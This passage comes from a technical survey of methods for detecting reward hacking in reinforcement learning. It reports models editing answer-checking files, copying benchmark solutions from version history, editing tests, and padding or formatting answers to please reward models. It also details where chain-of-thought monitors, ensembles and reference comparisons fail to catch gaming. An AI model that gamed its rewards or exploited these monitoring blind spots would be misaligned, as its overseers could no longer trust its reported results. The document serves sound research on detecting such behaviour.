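The sharpness of the curve depends on the training method. Suppose training can adjust only the log-odds and follows the plain gradient of expected reward. The probability p then grows at a rate proportional to p²(1 − p)², and rising from 0.01 percent to 50 percent takes about 380 times as long as rising from 10 percent to 90 percent. Under logistic growth, it takes about twice as long.

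The simple equation also takes the advantage s as given. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, examines where such advantages come from and introduces a framework for measuring the training pressures that make a trait more common. It predicts that, at a fixed amount of compute, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward. *Physics of RL*, an earlier toy model with a similar prediction, also assumes that the trained model gets better at a strategy by using it. A strategy with no initial advantage can then gain one, which would make its onset later than a constant s suggests. The post leaves open whether real runs follow S-shaped curves.

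Both works concern reward-seeking, in which a model reasons about what will earn reward and acts accordingly. *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (2026) warns against confusing this with gaming. The boat in CoastRunners gamed its reward without any concept of reward, and a reward-seeking model may decide against an exploit only because it expects to be caught.

*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) partly tests the simple equation. Models had to reach a target number by arithmetic, but they could also edit the file that checks the answer. Before reinforcement learning, the researchers trained three small models on 2,000 example solutions, of which 5, 10 or 20 percent cheated. With more cheating examples, gaming increased earlier. All three versions of Llama-3.2-3B ended up gaming about 80 percent of the time, as the equation predicts if the examples only affect the starting frequency.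 But Qwen2.5-3B levelled off at about 19 percent when 5 percent of the examples cheated, and at roughly 45 to 52 percent when 10 or 20 percent did. The equation can't produce this plateau, because any positive s eventually takes p to 100 percent.

### Dating the onset

*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* tested how precisely a detector can identify when gaming began. It trained a 4-billion-parameter model on instruction-following tasks and health questions. One language-model judge scored each answer against a rubric, and another added a bonus of 0.5 if the answer had a planted feature (certain words, a blessing, a particular format or self-praise). Gaming developed in six of the eight runs.

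Even with both scores available, the researchers had to define the onset. They smoothed two curves, the average bonus and the share of high-scoring answers with the planted feature, and found the first step at which both had passed their thresholds. They tried 12 pairs of thresholds and used the most common result as the reference. In five runs, the 12 results lay within 46 steps of one another. In the run with the format bonus, the results ranged from step 301 to step 443.

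Onsets ranged from step 68 to step 478. Features that often accompanied good answers early in training tended to take over sooner, perhaps because training reinforced them along with the good answers.

The detectors could not see how each total score divided into quality and bonus. Two were fixed monitors that judged the model's chain of thought one step at a time, with or without the score. The others were agents that could compare different stages of training and run calculations. They included the study's own Reward Hacking Detection Agent (RHDA) and Claude Code, a general coding agent, with several underlying models. Errors in the table are distances in training steps, summed over the runs in which the detector reported an onset.

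| Detector | Runs missed | Distance from reference onset | Distance outside reference range |
|---|---|---|---|
| RHDA, Qwen3.5-plus | 0 | 120 | 11 |
| RHDA, Qwen3.5-397B | 0 | 167 | 20 |
| Claude Code, Qwen | 0 | 198 | 80 |
| Claude Code, Sonnet | 0 | 269 | 86 |
| Claude Code, Opus | 0 | 274 | 224 |
| Claude Code, Haiku | 0 | 420 | 329 |
| Chain-of-thought monitor | 3 | 217 | 172 |
| Chain-of-thought monitor with score | 3 | 300 | 255 |

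The fixed monitors missed all three runs on health questions. When they did report an onset, they were off by an average of 72 steps without the score and 100 steps with it, compared with 20 for the best agent. An answer that ends with a blessing looks harmless on its own and becomes suspicious only when compared with earlier answers that had none.

The agents had some advantages that a developer watching a live run might lack. RHDA compares early and late stages of training, so it is better suited to dating the onset of gaming afterwards than to warning of it during a run. One of its tools checks for signs of bias, which may have helped it find planted features that resemble known ones. All six runs also contained gaming, so small errors here do not show that an agent would avoid a false alarm on a run without gaming.

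### Warnings before the onset

The research group EleutherAI tried in 2026 to predict gaming while it was still too rare to observe reliably. It used importance sampling, a way of estimating the probability of a rare event by making it more common and then correcting for that. The researchers gave a model the opening words of some reasoning that led towards an exploit, let it continue, and weighted each successful exploit by

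p(y) / q(y)

Here p(y) is the probability that the model under study would write the opening y, and q(y) is the probability that the model supplying the openings would write it. If these are one in a million and one in ten, each exploit that follows the opening counts as 0.00001 of an exploit. The supplying model was a copy of the model under study that the team had trained on exploits that contained no reasoning, so that its own reasoning would still resemble the original's.

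The resulting estimates were poor early in training. At the first checkpoint, the method estimated an exploit rate of 3 in a billion, while ordinary sampling found about 3 in 10,000. The trend in the estimates was more useful. For each type of exploit, the team measured how fast the estimate rose over the first checkpoints and used this to predict whether the model would eventually use that type of exploit in more than 10 percent of attempts. These predictions had an AUROC of 90 percent with two checkpoints and 100 percent with three, but 63 and 82 percent when an unrelated model supplied the openings.

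EleutherAI acknowledges that the perfect result comes from an easy test. The team used supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates example exploits, rather than reinforcement learning, in which it would have to discover them. Eight of the ten negative cases came from control models that had not trained on exploits. The method therefore mostly had to distinguish models that were learning to exploit from models that were not, whereas a developer needs to know whether a single ordinary training run will lead to exploits. The method also needs example exploits to produce the openings, so it is unlikely to find a kind of exploit that nobody has thought of.

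The underestimates arise because the method starts the model off with deliberate reasoning about an exploit, whereas many early exploits looked accidental. At step 15, 62.5 percent of the successful exploits had no word such as "exploit" or "cheat" in the reasoning. By step 44, this had fallen to 16.7 percent. A monitor that looks for stated intentions could therefore miss gaming when it first appears.

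### Honest jumps and slow exploits

A legitimate method would spread along the same curve as an exploit if both had the same reward advantage and starting frequency, because the selection equation has no term for what the designers wanted.

Genuine skills do seem to appear suddenly. 张's *我们距离RSI还有多远？* ("How far are we from RSI?", meaning recursive self-improvement) reports that Charlie O'Neill, who leads model training at Baseten, said on a podcast that a model's pass rate on a single task may jump from 0.5 percent to 90 percent during reinforcement learning. These jumps look like steady progress when averaged over dozens of tasks.

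Choosing what to plot is difficult. An alarm on individual tasks would go off whenever the model learned something. Averaging over 50 tasks would remove most of those alarms, but an exploit that took one task from 0 to 100 percent would raise the average by only 2 points. Plotting the frequency of a particular behaviour avoids some of these problems, but someone has to know which behaviour to plot. A jump is still useful to a human inspector, who can compare answers from just before and just after it. The score that TRACE computes from shortened reasoning also rises at the onset of some exploits, which could help inspectors decide which jumps to examine first.

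Gaming can also spread too slowly to look like a jump. In the run with the format bonus, the share of answers with the planted format took about 140 steps to rise from 20 to 30 percent, whatever the size of the bonus. This gives an s of about 0.004 in the simple equation, so going from 10 to 90 percent would take more than 1,100 steps. The format was probably difficult for the model, since it produced the format only 66 percent of the time when asked directly, compared with at least 95 percent for the other features.

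Over those 140 steps, the share rose by about 0.07 percentage points per step. With 256 answers per step, random variation alone would be around 2.7 points, so comparing neighbouring steps would not reveal the rise. Comparing answers 200 steps apart probably would, but the difference would also include changes from legitimate learning in between.

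## Behaviour that departs from a trusted policy or from other agents

A developer can compare a policy with a fixed reference, such as a policy that people already trust or a group of other agents doing the same work, instead of with its own recent past. For example, a car parked on a ramp stands out against cars that merge, even if the parking developed gradually during training. This comparison works only if the reference behaves acceptably and gaming moves behaviour further from it than honest improvement does. Developers can inspect the reference in advance, but they can't know how far honest improvement will move behaviour away from it, since the point of training is to get behaviour that the reference doesn't have.

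### Comparing actions with a trusted policy

In 2022 Pan and colleagues built a benchmark for this task, Polynomaly, from the traffic and epidemic simulations in which they had seen larger networks switch abruptly to gaming. For each task they supplied a small or medium-sized network as the trusted policy, because networks of that size earned a reasonable true reward without gaming. Their detectors give an unknown policy an anomaly score as follows:

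1. Run the unknown policy in the simulator, 5 times for traffic and 32 times for the epidemic.
2. At every tenth step in traffic, or every step in the epidemic, record how likely the unknown policy is to take each action.
3. Calculate how likely the trusted policy would be to take each action in the same situation.
4. Measure the distance between the two distributions.
5. Combine the distances into one score, using either their mean or their range (the largest minus the smallest).

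For the fourth step, Pan and colleagues used two measures. The Jensen–Shannon divergence compares each distribution with the average of the two, M = ½(P + Q):

JSD(P‖Q) = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M)

The Hellinger distance, which many textbooks would call the squared Hellinger distance, is

H(P, Q) = ½ Σ (√P(a) − √Q(a))²

where the sum runs over the possible actions a. In the epidemic simulation, a policy can tighten, keep or loosen restrictions. If the trusted policy would do these with probabilities of 10, 80 and 10 percent, and the unknown policy with 80, 10 and 10 percent, the Jensen–Shannon divergence is 0.31 out of a possible 0.69 and the Hellinger distance is 0.33 out of a possible 1. Unlike the ordinary KL divergence, neither measure becomes infinite when the unknown policy does something that the trusted policy never would.

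The table gives the AUROC of three detectors on the five tasks.

| Task | Policies (problematic) | Mean Jensen–Shannon | Mean Hellinger | Range Hellinger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merging, misweighted reward | 10 (7) | 81.0% | 81.0% | 76.2% |
| Merging, speed measured only near the merge | 16 (9) | 74.6% | 74.6% | 57.1% |
| Merging, speed in place of commute time | 23 (7) | 52.7% | 55.4% | 71.4% |
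| Bottleneck, misweighted reward | 12 (9) | 88.9% | 88.9% | 74.1% |
| Epidemic, political cost ignored | 13 (6) | 45.2% | 59.5% | 88.1% |

Every detector falls below 60 percent on at least one task. The mean Jensen–Shannon divergence did well on the traffic bottleneck but slightly worse than chance on the epidemic, where the detector using the range of Hellinger distances reached 88.1 percent. The mean distances barely detected the parked car in the third row's task. The trusted policy for that task was a network with only four hidden units, so it may have been a poor guide to sensible driving on the ramp.

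The choice between mean and range matters because policies can depart from the trusted policy in different ways. If a policy's distance from the trusted one is 0.8 on 10 days of a 200-day epidemic and 0.01 on the rest, its mean distance is about 0.05 and its range is 0.79. A policy that differs by a steady 0.1 every day has twice the mean and a range of zero. The early tightening by the larger epidemic networks may have taken only a few unusual decisions, which would explain why the range worked better there. A developer who doesn't know what the gaming looks like can't know which measure to use.

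These percentages also rest on very few policies. At the bottleneck, one author labelled nine policies problematic and only three acceptable, and the best detectors correctly ordered 24 of the 27 resulting pairs. Pan and colleagues also report the best F1 that each detector could reach at any threshold. For the first task in the table, this is 0.824 for all three detectors, the same score a detector would get by flagging all 10 policies.

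### Comparing where a policy ends up

*Preventing Reward Hacking with Occupancy Measure Regularization* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024), the first version of *Correlated Proxies*, argues that a detector should compare the situations that policies reach as well as the actions they choose. In the paper's example of a car on a coastal road beside a cliff, a small increase in the chance of a sharp right turn hardly changes the car's actions but greatly changes where it ends up.

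Suppose the trusted car swerves off the road with probability 0.0001 at each decision and the new car with probability 0.01. The Hellinger distance between their actions is only about 0.004. But over 300 decisions, the new car has a 95 percent chance of going over the cliff, compared with 3 percent for the trusted car. If a crashed car stays where it lands, the new car spends 68 percent of its time at the bottom on average, and the trusted car 1.5 percent. Conversely, a car that constantly makes small corrections to the left and right differs from one that steers smoothly at every decision, but stays on the same road.

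The occupancy measure of a policy π consists of the frequencies that Karwowski and colleagues used as coordinates, one for each state s and action a:

μ_π(s, a) = (1 − γ) · E[ Σ γᵗ · 1(sₜ = s and aₜ = a) ]

The sum runs over time steps t. The indicator 1(…) equals 1 when the policy is in that state and takes that action, and 0 otherwise. The discount factor γ is below 1, so later steps count for less. The factor (1 − γ) makes the values add up to 1.

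If every reward lies between 0 and 1, and J(π) is a policy's average discounted reward, then

|J(π) − J(π_ref)| ≤ Σ |μ_π(s, a) − μ_ref(s, a)|

for any reward function at all. A policy with an occupancy distance of 0.1 from the reference therefore can't have lost more than 0.1 of true reward, even if nobody knows what the true reward is. This makes a small distance reassuring, as long as the reference is good enough. A large distance allows a large loss of true reward, but it allows a large gain just as well. The corresponding bound for action distances is weaker by a factor of 1/(1 − γ), which is 100 when γ is 0.99.

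Action distance and occupancy distance can disagree, as in a simple grid world where a robot earns true reward for watering tomatoes. When the robot stands at a sprinkler, it perceives all the tomatoes as watered and collects a high proxy reward. Laidlaw and colleagues compared a safe but mediocre policy with one that waters the tomatoes well and one that goes to the sprinkler. The sprinkler policy was closer to the safe policy in action distance, but the policy that waters well was closer in occupancy distance because it and the safe policy both spend most of their time watering.

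They tested detection directly in a tomato grid world and three simulations from Pan and colleagues: traffic, the epidemic and insulin treatment. In the grid world, the safe policy had learned from the true reward but took a random action 10 percent of the time. In the simulations, the safe policy imitated a standard model of human driving for traffic, a conventional controller for insulin, and a mixture of real government strategies and hand-written ones for the epidemic. Occupancy is too complicated to calculate exactly in such simulations, so the team trained a second network, a discriminator, to identify which policy a given state and action came from. The better the discriminator separates the two policies, the further apart they are.

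Laidlaw and colleagues divided each training run into ten segments and counted a segment as gaming if the policy earned more proxy reward but less true reward than the safe policy. The table gives the AUROC of each distance.

| Simulation | Occupancy distance | Action distance |
|---|---|---|
| Tomatoes | 100% | 89% |
| Traffic | 100% | 98% |
| Insulin | 99% | 79% |
| Epidemic | 94% | 82% |

Occupancy distance did best in all four, but the test was easier than the problem a developer would face. The segments came from all of the team's training runs, including many that penalised distance from the safe policy. A strong penalty both keeps a policy close to the safe one and stops it from gaming, so many of the honest segments were close to the safe policy because the penalty had kept them there. This may be why action distance reached 98 percent in traffic, while the detectors in Polynomaly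 got between 53 and 71 percent with the same proxy (average speed in place of commute time).

In the insulin simulation, where all rewards are negative and in thousands, training on the proxy alone lowered the true reward from the safe policy's −73 to −599. The best penalty on action distance raised it to −73, and the best penalty on occupancy distance raised it to −49. Finding the best penalty strength requires the true reward, so Laidlaw and colleagues also tried a rule that doesn't use it. They increased the penalty in steps and chose the strength at which the distance fell most sharply. In traffic, this rule gave a true reward of −1.25 with the occupancy penalty, better than the safe policy's −2.28. With the action penalty it gave −55.1, only slightly better than the −57.4 from training without a penalty.

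For a chatbot, the two distances are equal when measured as KL divergences. Laidlaw and colleagues proved this from the fact that the state is the text so far, and only one sequence of words leads to any given text. The distances may differ for coding agents, because many different sequences of commands can leave a project's files in the same condition. A detector that compared files might therefore measure two agents as close when a detector that compared commands would not.

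### Comparing coding agents with one another

Distances between action probabilities are of little use to someone who has only the transcripts of several commercial agents. Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan (2026), in *Hodoscope*, describe a tool that looks for actions which one group of transcripts contains more often than others do. The groups can be different models on one benchmark or one model on different sets of tasks. The tool works in four stages:

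1. A language model summarises each action, such as a command or a file edit, in two short lines that give what the agent did and why. It leaves out project names, so that searches for a function in two different projects get nearly the same summary.
2. An embedding model turns each summary into a list of 3,072 numbers that are similar for similar summaries. An algorithm called t-SNE then places the actions on a flat map, with similar ones close together.
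3. For each group g, the tool estimates how densely the group's actions cover each point p on the map, and subtracts the average density of the other groups.
4. A person looks at the areas where the difference is large, or reads through a ranked list of actions. Each new action on the list combines a large density difference with a large distance from the actions already chosen, so that the list doesn't keep returning to the same cluster.

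The quantity in the third stage is

Δ_g(p) = f_g(p) − (1/(K − 1)) · Σ f_h(p)

where f_g is the density of group g, K is the number of groups, and the sum runs over every other group h. Nothing in the calculation refers to cheating. The person has to decide whether a distinctive action is a problem.

Zhong and colleagues found a new flaw this way in Commit0, a benchmark that removes code from software libraries and asks agents to rewrite it. The benchmark's designers had left each project's version history in place, so an agent could look up the original code. When the team compared the 15 available models, MiniMax-M2.5 stood out for a cluster of commands that read the history. These commands made up 163 of its 940 actions.

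The maintainers removed the history and ran the evaluation again. MiniMax-M2.5's score fell from 50.0 to 18.8 percent, and it took 1,404 seconds instead of 376, which suggests that copying had also made it faster. Four other models lost 12 to 13 points each. All of these scores are multiples of one sixteenth, so the benchmark probably had 16 tasks. If so, MiniMax-M2.5 went from eight solved tasks to three, and each of the others lost two. Ordinary variation between runs could explain a loss of two tasks, but probably not a loss of five.

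The team also used the tool to rediscover two known problems:

- **ImpossibleBench:** This benchmark contains coding tasks that an agent can pass only by cheating. The team compared GPT-5's actions on these tasks with its actions on the original, solvable versions. Several clusters were peculiar to the impossible tasks, including edits to the tests and code written to handle one particular test.
- **SWE-bench:** An evaluation of the model iQuest-Coder-V1 had used outdated files that exposed future fixes in the version history. Compared with four other models, iQuest-Coder-V1 had a distinct cluster of commands that read this history, although they made up only 2 percent of its actions.

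In each of the three cases, the researchers needed less than 10 minutes and looked at no more than 12 actions. An automated judge might have missed the SWE-bench exploit. When the researchers showed Claude Opus 4.6 one of the history commands, it called the command "a routine investigation step" and flagged it only after they described the exploit.

### How much the comparison contributes

Zhong and colleagues measured the saving in effort by counting how many actions a reviewer would read before reaching the first clear case of gaming. They also removed or replaced parts of the tool. The figures are averages over 10 runs, each with a random half of the actions.

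| Order of review | Commit0 | ImpossibleBench | SWE-bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full tool | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| No comparison with other groups | 1 | 62 | 4 |
| No density information | 11 | 149 | 40 |
| No summaries | 3 | 8 | 31 |
| Older, cheaper language models | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Standard clustering method (HDBSCAN) | 4 | 20 | 87 |
| Random order | 6 | 91 | 29 |

Compared with random order, the full tool reduces the number of actions a reviewer has to read by a factor of 6 on Commit0, about 10 on SWE-bench and 23 on ImpossibleBench. In random order, that number is roughly the inverse of the share of the target group's actions that are gaming, which is 17.3 percent on Commit0, 3.3 percent on SWE-bench and 1.1 percent on ImpossibleBench. A good ranking can therefore save more reading when the exploit is rarer, unless it is so rare that it no longer forms a cluster. Running the tool on the 11,855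 actions in the SWE-bench comparison cost about $35.

The row without comparisons between groups is the most relevant to this signal. That version ranks actions higher if they are common within the target group and ignores the other groups. It did as well as the full tool on Commit0 and almost as well on SWE-bench. The comparison clearly helped only on ImpossibleBench, where results without it varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 72. So most of the evidence that departing from other agents reveals gaming comes from one benchmark, which compared solvable tasks with tasks that the designers had made impossible.

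The test also starts with the group that contained the gaming. A reviewer of 15 models who doesn't know which one to suspect has to check the top of 15 lists. This is still far less work than reading whole transcripts, but the reviewer has to recognise the exploit on sight, and someone in a hurry could mistake a command that reads version history for a harmless one, as Opus did.

Once someone has recognised an exploit, they can describe it to an automated judge so that the judge can detect it. Zhong and colleagues tried this with six examples from ImpossibleBench. The AUROC of GPT-4o-mini rose from 62 to 68 percent, but that of GPT-5.4-mini fell from 97 to 93 percent, perhaps because the examples led it to overlook other kinds of cheating.

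### When every agent games in the same way

Subtracting one group's behaviour from another's removes whatever they have in common. This was partly a problem in Commit0, where the flaw had inflated the scores of at least five models. The tool still found it because MiniMax-M2.5 relied on the version history far more than the other models did. If all 15 models had read the history equally often, the difference in density would have been close to zero, and the reviewer would have had to use the ranking without comparisons.

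A trusted policy that games the specification is worse, because an honest policy would then look anomalous. This could easily happen if a developer uses the model from the start of reinforcement learning as the trusted policy. In the Countdown-Code experiment, for example, that model would already have learned to cheat some of the time.

Choosing a reference model involves a trade-off. A recent model with similar training may have learned the same exploits as the model under review. An older or weaker model, the kind of comparison Zhong and colleagues suggest, is less likely to share them, but it also differs in many harmless ways that a reviewer must read through. Comparing one model's behaviour across several benchmarks avoids both problems if the exploit depends on a flaw in only one of them. It would not help with a habit the model shows on every benchmark, such as flattering whoever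 grades its work.

*Using Grounded Theory for Agent Behavior Analysis at Scale* (Lu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes AutoTraceGT, a system that does not need a comparison group. It uses language models to label what an agent does in each transcript, then sorts the labels into categories until new transcripts stop adding any. On three benchmarks, the categories covered between 74 and 91 percent of the types of failure that human experts had identified. An exploit that every agent uses could appear as one of these categories. However, the system tags each category by whether the runs it came from succeeded or failed, and a run that successfully games its evaluator counts as a success, so someone who looked for problems only among the failures would miss the exploit.

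### When a better agent is simply different

*A gated Wordle testbed for hacking-vs-benign attribution from logs* (2026) tests the assumption that gaming moves behaviour further from the reference than honest improvement does. A language model with half a billion parameters played Wordle, where the player has six guesses to find a secret word. After each guess, a green tile marks a correct letter in the right place, and a yellow tile marks a correct letter in the wrong place. The flawed reward gave more for yellow tiles than for green ones, while the true score depended on solving the puzzle quickly. Because there were only 156 possible words, the experimenter could calculate exactly how likely any policy was to make any guess.

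Seven attempts to produce gaming with reinforcement learning failed, and some produced better players instead. The experimenter then trained the model to imitate a scripted player that collected yellow tiles. One resulting policy solved 64.5 percent of its games, compared with 58.0 percent for the honest reference, but it took longer, so its true score was lower (0.207 compared with 0.256).

The detector used 2,000 recorded games by the reference policy, which chose a random word 15 percent of the time. It gave each game a weight w, equal to how many times likelier the new policy was to make the same guesses, and calculated the effective sample size as a share of the n games:

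ESS = (Σ w)² / (n · Σ w²)

This is 1 if the two policies play identically, and close to 0 if a few games carry nearly all the weight. The experimenter treated any value below 0.05 as an alarm.

All three gaming policies in this test scored 0.00. The alarm separated them from a harmless variant of the reference, which scored 0.64, and from a policy that had trained on the flawed reward without learning to game it, which scored 0.48. But it also went off for the best of the honestly improved policies, which scored 0.03. The experimenter then tried six diagnostics on a gaming policy and an honest one whose weights varied by the same amount, and none passed the test for being specific to gaming.

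It looked more promising to measure how often a policy chose words that the reference would play only as random exploration. This share was at most 5 percent for honest policies and 15 to 16 percent for gaming ones, but it was also 12 percent for a policy that was simply bad at both the flawed reward and the real game. The experimenter didn't build a gaming policy that stays within the reference's usual choices, or an honest one that makes very different choices, and either could break the pattern. These results come from a single training seed with a very small model that learned gaming by imitation. Even so, one honest policy that moves as far from the reference as a gaming one is enough to show that distance alone can't tell them apart.

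A developer can do better by weighing the distance against what the policy has gained. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, prove a lower bound on true improvement that does this. Let r be the correlation between proxy and true reward under the reference policy. Let g be the new policy's gain in proxy reward, in standard deviations of that reward under the reference. The gain in true reward, in its own standard deviations, is then at least

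r · g − √(1 − r²) · √(χ² − g²)

χ² is another measure of the distance between occupancy measures. It is calculated by dividing the probability of each state and action under the new policy by its probability under the reference, averaging this ratio over what the new policy does, and subtracting 1. For a positive g, the bound guarantees an improvement whenever χ² is less than g²/(1 − r²). If r is 0.8 and the policy has gained one standard deviation, the guarantee holds up to a χ² of about 2.8. If the policy has gained two standard deviations, it holds up to four times that value.

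In large samples, the effective sample size is 1/(1 + χ²), with χ² measured over whole games instead of single steps. The harmless Wordle variant's 0.64 corresponds to a χ² of about 0.6, and the honest improver's 0.03 to about 32. Even with a correlation of 0.8, a policy with a χ² of 32 would need a proxy gain of about 3.4 standard deviations before a bound of this kind could clear it of gaming. The bound would therefore probably have failed to clear the honest improver, even though it was better.

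Using the bound also requires an estimate of r, which means measuring the true reward on at least a sample of the reference's behaviour. The bound applies only if the new policy never does anything that the reference never does. For behaviour that the reference never shows, the correlation puts no limit on the true reward, which Liu and colleagues note could be arbitrarily bad. Such behaviour may well include both exploits and solutions that nobody has thought of.

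## Disagreement between evaluators

A developer can have several evaluators score the same response and look for gaps between their scores. For example, a reward model that overrates long answers would score a long answer higher than one that doesn't. This can work even when all the agents use the same exploit, in which case comparing them with one another fails.

Using disagreement to detect gaming assumes that an exploit fools some evaluators and not others, so their errors must be at least partly independent. Developers rely on the same assumption when they average the scores of several reward models (an ensemble) to make training harder to game, because independent errors tend to cancel. Afrin and Shihab worked out how these two uses of multiple evaluators are related, and their result casts doubt on treating agreement as a sign of safety.

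### What disagreement measures

Suppose J evaluators score a response, and each score is the response's true quality plus an error. The errors have mean zero and variance σ², and the average correlation between two evaluators' errors is ρ. The panel's averaged error ē then has variance

Var(ē) = (1/J²) · (Jσ² + J(J − 1)ρσ²) = σ² · (1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J)

The first term in the middle expression comes from the evaluators' individual variances, and the second from the J(J − 1) ordered pairs of evaluators.

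Disagreement, D, is the average squared distance between the individual scores and the panel's mean score. True quality drops out, because it is the same for every evaluator. For any set of numbers, the average of the squares equals the square of the average plus the average squared distance from the average. For the errors, this means that σ² = Var(ē) + E[D], so the expected disagreement is

E[D] = σ² · (1 − ρ)(J − 1)/J

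With five evaluators and σ² = 1, the two quantities are:

| Correlation ρ | Variance of the averaged error | Expected disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| 0.8 | 0.84 | 0.16 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

The panel whose errors have a correlation of 0.8 disagrees only a fifth as much as the panel with independent errors, but the variance of its averaged error is more than four times as large. Adding evaluators of the same kind hardly reduces this variance, which falls from 0.84 to 0.80 with 50 of them.

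The table compares panels whose members are equally accurate. Within a single panel, individual errors can grow during training while the correlation between them stays the same, and then disagreement and the averaged error rise together. A rise in disagreement during training can therefore be informative, even though low disagreement is not reassuring.

Disagreement can also come from differences that have nothing to do with gaming. If one of five evaluators scores every answer to a particular prompt one point lower, the disagreement rises by 0.16. That would double the figure for the panel with a correlation of 0.8, although it does not change which answer wins. Subtracting each evaluator's average score for the prompt from that evaluator's scores removes the problem.

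### Why the scores cannot reveal a shared error

A shared error is one that all the evaluators make together. Suppose a model answers a prompt half the time with a list and half the time in prose, and every evaluator gives the list 8 points and the prose 4. Many different states of affairs would produce these scores, including:

| Quality of the list | Quality of the prose | Shared error |
|---|---|---|
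| 8 | 4 | None |
| 6 | 6 | +2 for the list, −2 for the prose |
| 4 | 8 | +4 for the list, −4 for the prose |

There is no disagreement in any of the three cases, but in the last one the evaluators prefer the worse answer.

The proof by Afrin and Shihab generalises this example. It uses any function h of the prompt and response that averages zero over the responses to each prompt. Adding h to the true quality and subtracting it from every evaluator's error leaves the scores unchanged, because the two changes cancel. Disagreement is also unchanged, because every evaluator's error moves by the same amount. But the averaged error changes by −h. Since h could be almost anything, no calculation that uses only the scores can recover the shared error.

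This is close to the mirror-world argument of Everitt and colleagues, and it is open to the same objection, that some choices of h imply that gibberish is excellent, which nobody would believe. Afrin and Shihab accept that further assumptions about how errors arise can solve the problem. They mention CARE, which estimates quality by modelling the shared influences on evaluators' scores.

The other solution is to measure quality from outside the panel, usually with a stronger evaluator. If that evaluator's scores contain independent noise with variance τ², the same noise appears in the measured error of every panel member. The measured variance of the averaged error then rises by τ² while disagreement stays the same, which is the same effect a shared error would have.

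Two outside evaluators with independent errors would solve this problem. When errors are measured against each evaluator separately, the evaluators' own noise drops out of the covariance between the two sets of measurements. Such a pair may be hard to find. Afrin and Shihab compared two held-out reward models from different families. The rank correlation between their scores was 0.42 on grade-school maths problems and −0.21 on open-ended prompts, where no exact check exists. On the open-ended prompts, the two models tended to rank answers in opposite orders.

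### Picking the best of many answers

The danger of a shared error depends on how hard a developer optimises against the panel. The simplest form of optimisation is to have a model write K answers and keep the one with the highest average score. This favours good answers, but it also favours answers that the panel overrates. If very large errors are no more common than under a normal distribution, the winning answer's score exceeds its quality on average by at most

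√(2v · ln K)

where v is the variance of the averaged error and the evaluators have no overall bias on the prompt. With 32 answers, this limit is 1.2 for the independent panel in the first table and 2.4 for the panel with a correlation of 0.8, in units of one evaluator's standard error. The quality lost by not choosing the best answer is at most twice as large as this.

Afrin and Shihab tested real reward models on 200 prompts, using a held-out reward model as a stand-in for true quality. Two small language models generated 32 answers to each prompt. The panel of four reward models contained two versions of one model and two models from other families.

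| Model that wrote the answers | Evaluators | Overstatement of the winner's quality | Quality lost | Effective number of evaluators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2 | 1 | 1.19 | 1.80 | 1.00 |
| SmolLM2 | 4 | 0.80 | 1.62 | 1.56 |
| Qwen-0.5B | 1 | 1.27 | 1.72 | 1.00 |
| Qwen-0.5B | 4 | 0.69 | 1.45 | 1.49 |

The effective number of evaluators is how many independent evaluators would give an average as noisy as the ensemble's. For J equally accurate evaluators whose errors have pairwise correlation ρ, it is J/(1 + (J − 1)ρ), so an effective number of 1.5 from 4 evaluators corresponds to a correlation of about 0.55. The real correlation may be lower, because noise in the held-out reward model looks like error that the evaluators share.

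A panel of four evaluators reduced the overstatement by a third or more but reduced the loss of quality by only 10 to 16 percent. Larger and more varied panels may not do much better. Afrin and Shihab cite a 2026 study by Guneet Kohli in which nine frontier models from seven families, acting as judges, were equivalent to about two independent votes.

A second experiment avoided the noisy measure of quality by using maths problems with known answers. The model that wrote the answers got only 3 percent of them right. Of 120 test problems, 44 had a correct answer among the 32 candidates. Selecting by the average score of five reward models gave a correct answer for 12 problems. Subtracting points for disagreement gave one for 13, a difference that could easily be chance. Disagreement therefore added almost nothing to the average, although panels of five picked correct answers 2.8 percentage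 points more often than single reward models.

### What a whole ensemble can reward

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, showed that disagreement between reward models can rise during training without revealing the gaming. They pretrained a language model five times with different random seeds, then fine-tuned each version five times on the same preference data, producing 25 reward models for each task and model size. All 25 were about equally accurate on held-out preference data.

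The reward models began to diverge when a policy trained against one of them. On a task that involved summarising Reddit posts, they ranked the policy's summaries less and less alike, especially if they came from different pretraining runs. This is what the signal is supposed to do. Using an ensemble also helped. When the reward models picked the best of many summaries, an ensemble of five with different pretraining chose summaries that beat the starting model's 90 percent of the time, compared with 85.3 percent for a single reward model. (A larger reward model decided which summary was better.)

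But some exploits worked on every member of the ensemble. In the data for training a helpful assistant, lists made up about 8 percent of both the preferred and the rejected answers, which gave no sign that the human raters liked lists. After reinforcement learning against the ensemble, about half of the policy's answers were lists. The same thing happened when the policy trained against any of three individual members.

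The summaries also doubled in length when the policy trained against an ensemble, although the summaries people had preferred were only slightly longer than the ones they had rejected. In a separate task that rewarded factual consistency, the summaries became shorter and left out numbers, presumably because this avoided numerical errors.

Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that ensembles estimate their uncertainty well near the boundary between preferred and rejected answers, but that far from the training data the members may all extrapolate in the same wrong direction. On the Reddit task, a developer who plotted average disagreement would have seen it rise. But if the developer then read only the summaries with the most disagreement, they could have missed that summaries in general were getting longer, because the reward models scored length similarly.

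These reward models were small by current standards, with at most 3 billion parameters, and differed only in their random seeds and the data those seeds selected. A panel of models from different companies should be more varied, but Kohli's estimate of two effective votes suggests that its members would still share many errors.

### Whether disagreement tracks the damage

More recently, Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (*Pessimism's Paradox*, 2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter model on preference data with a weak, medium or strong penalty for moving away from its starting point. They then trained each version by reinforcement learning against an ensemble of three smaller reward models, and used accuracy on maths problems as the true objective. They measured damage by adding up, over the run, how far growth in the proxy reward exceeded growth in accuracy.

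| Penalty in the first stage | Average disagreement | Damage |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 1.80 | 31.1 |
| Medium | 2.03 | 43.0 |
| Strong | 2.09 | 145.8 |

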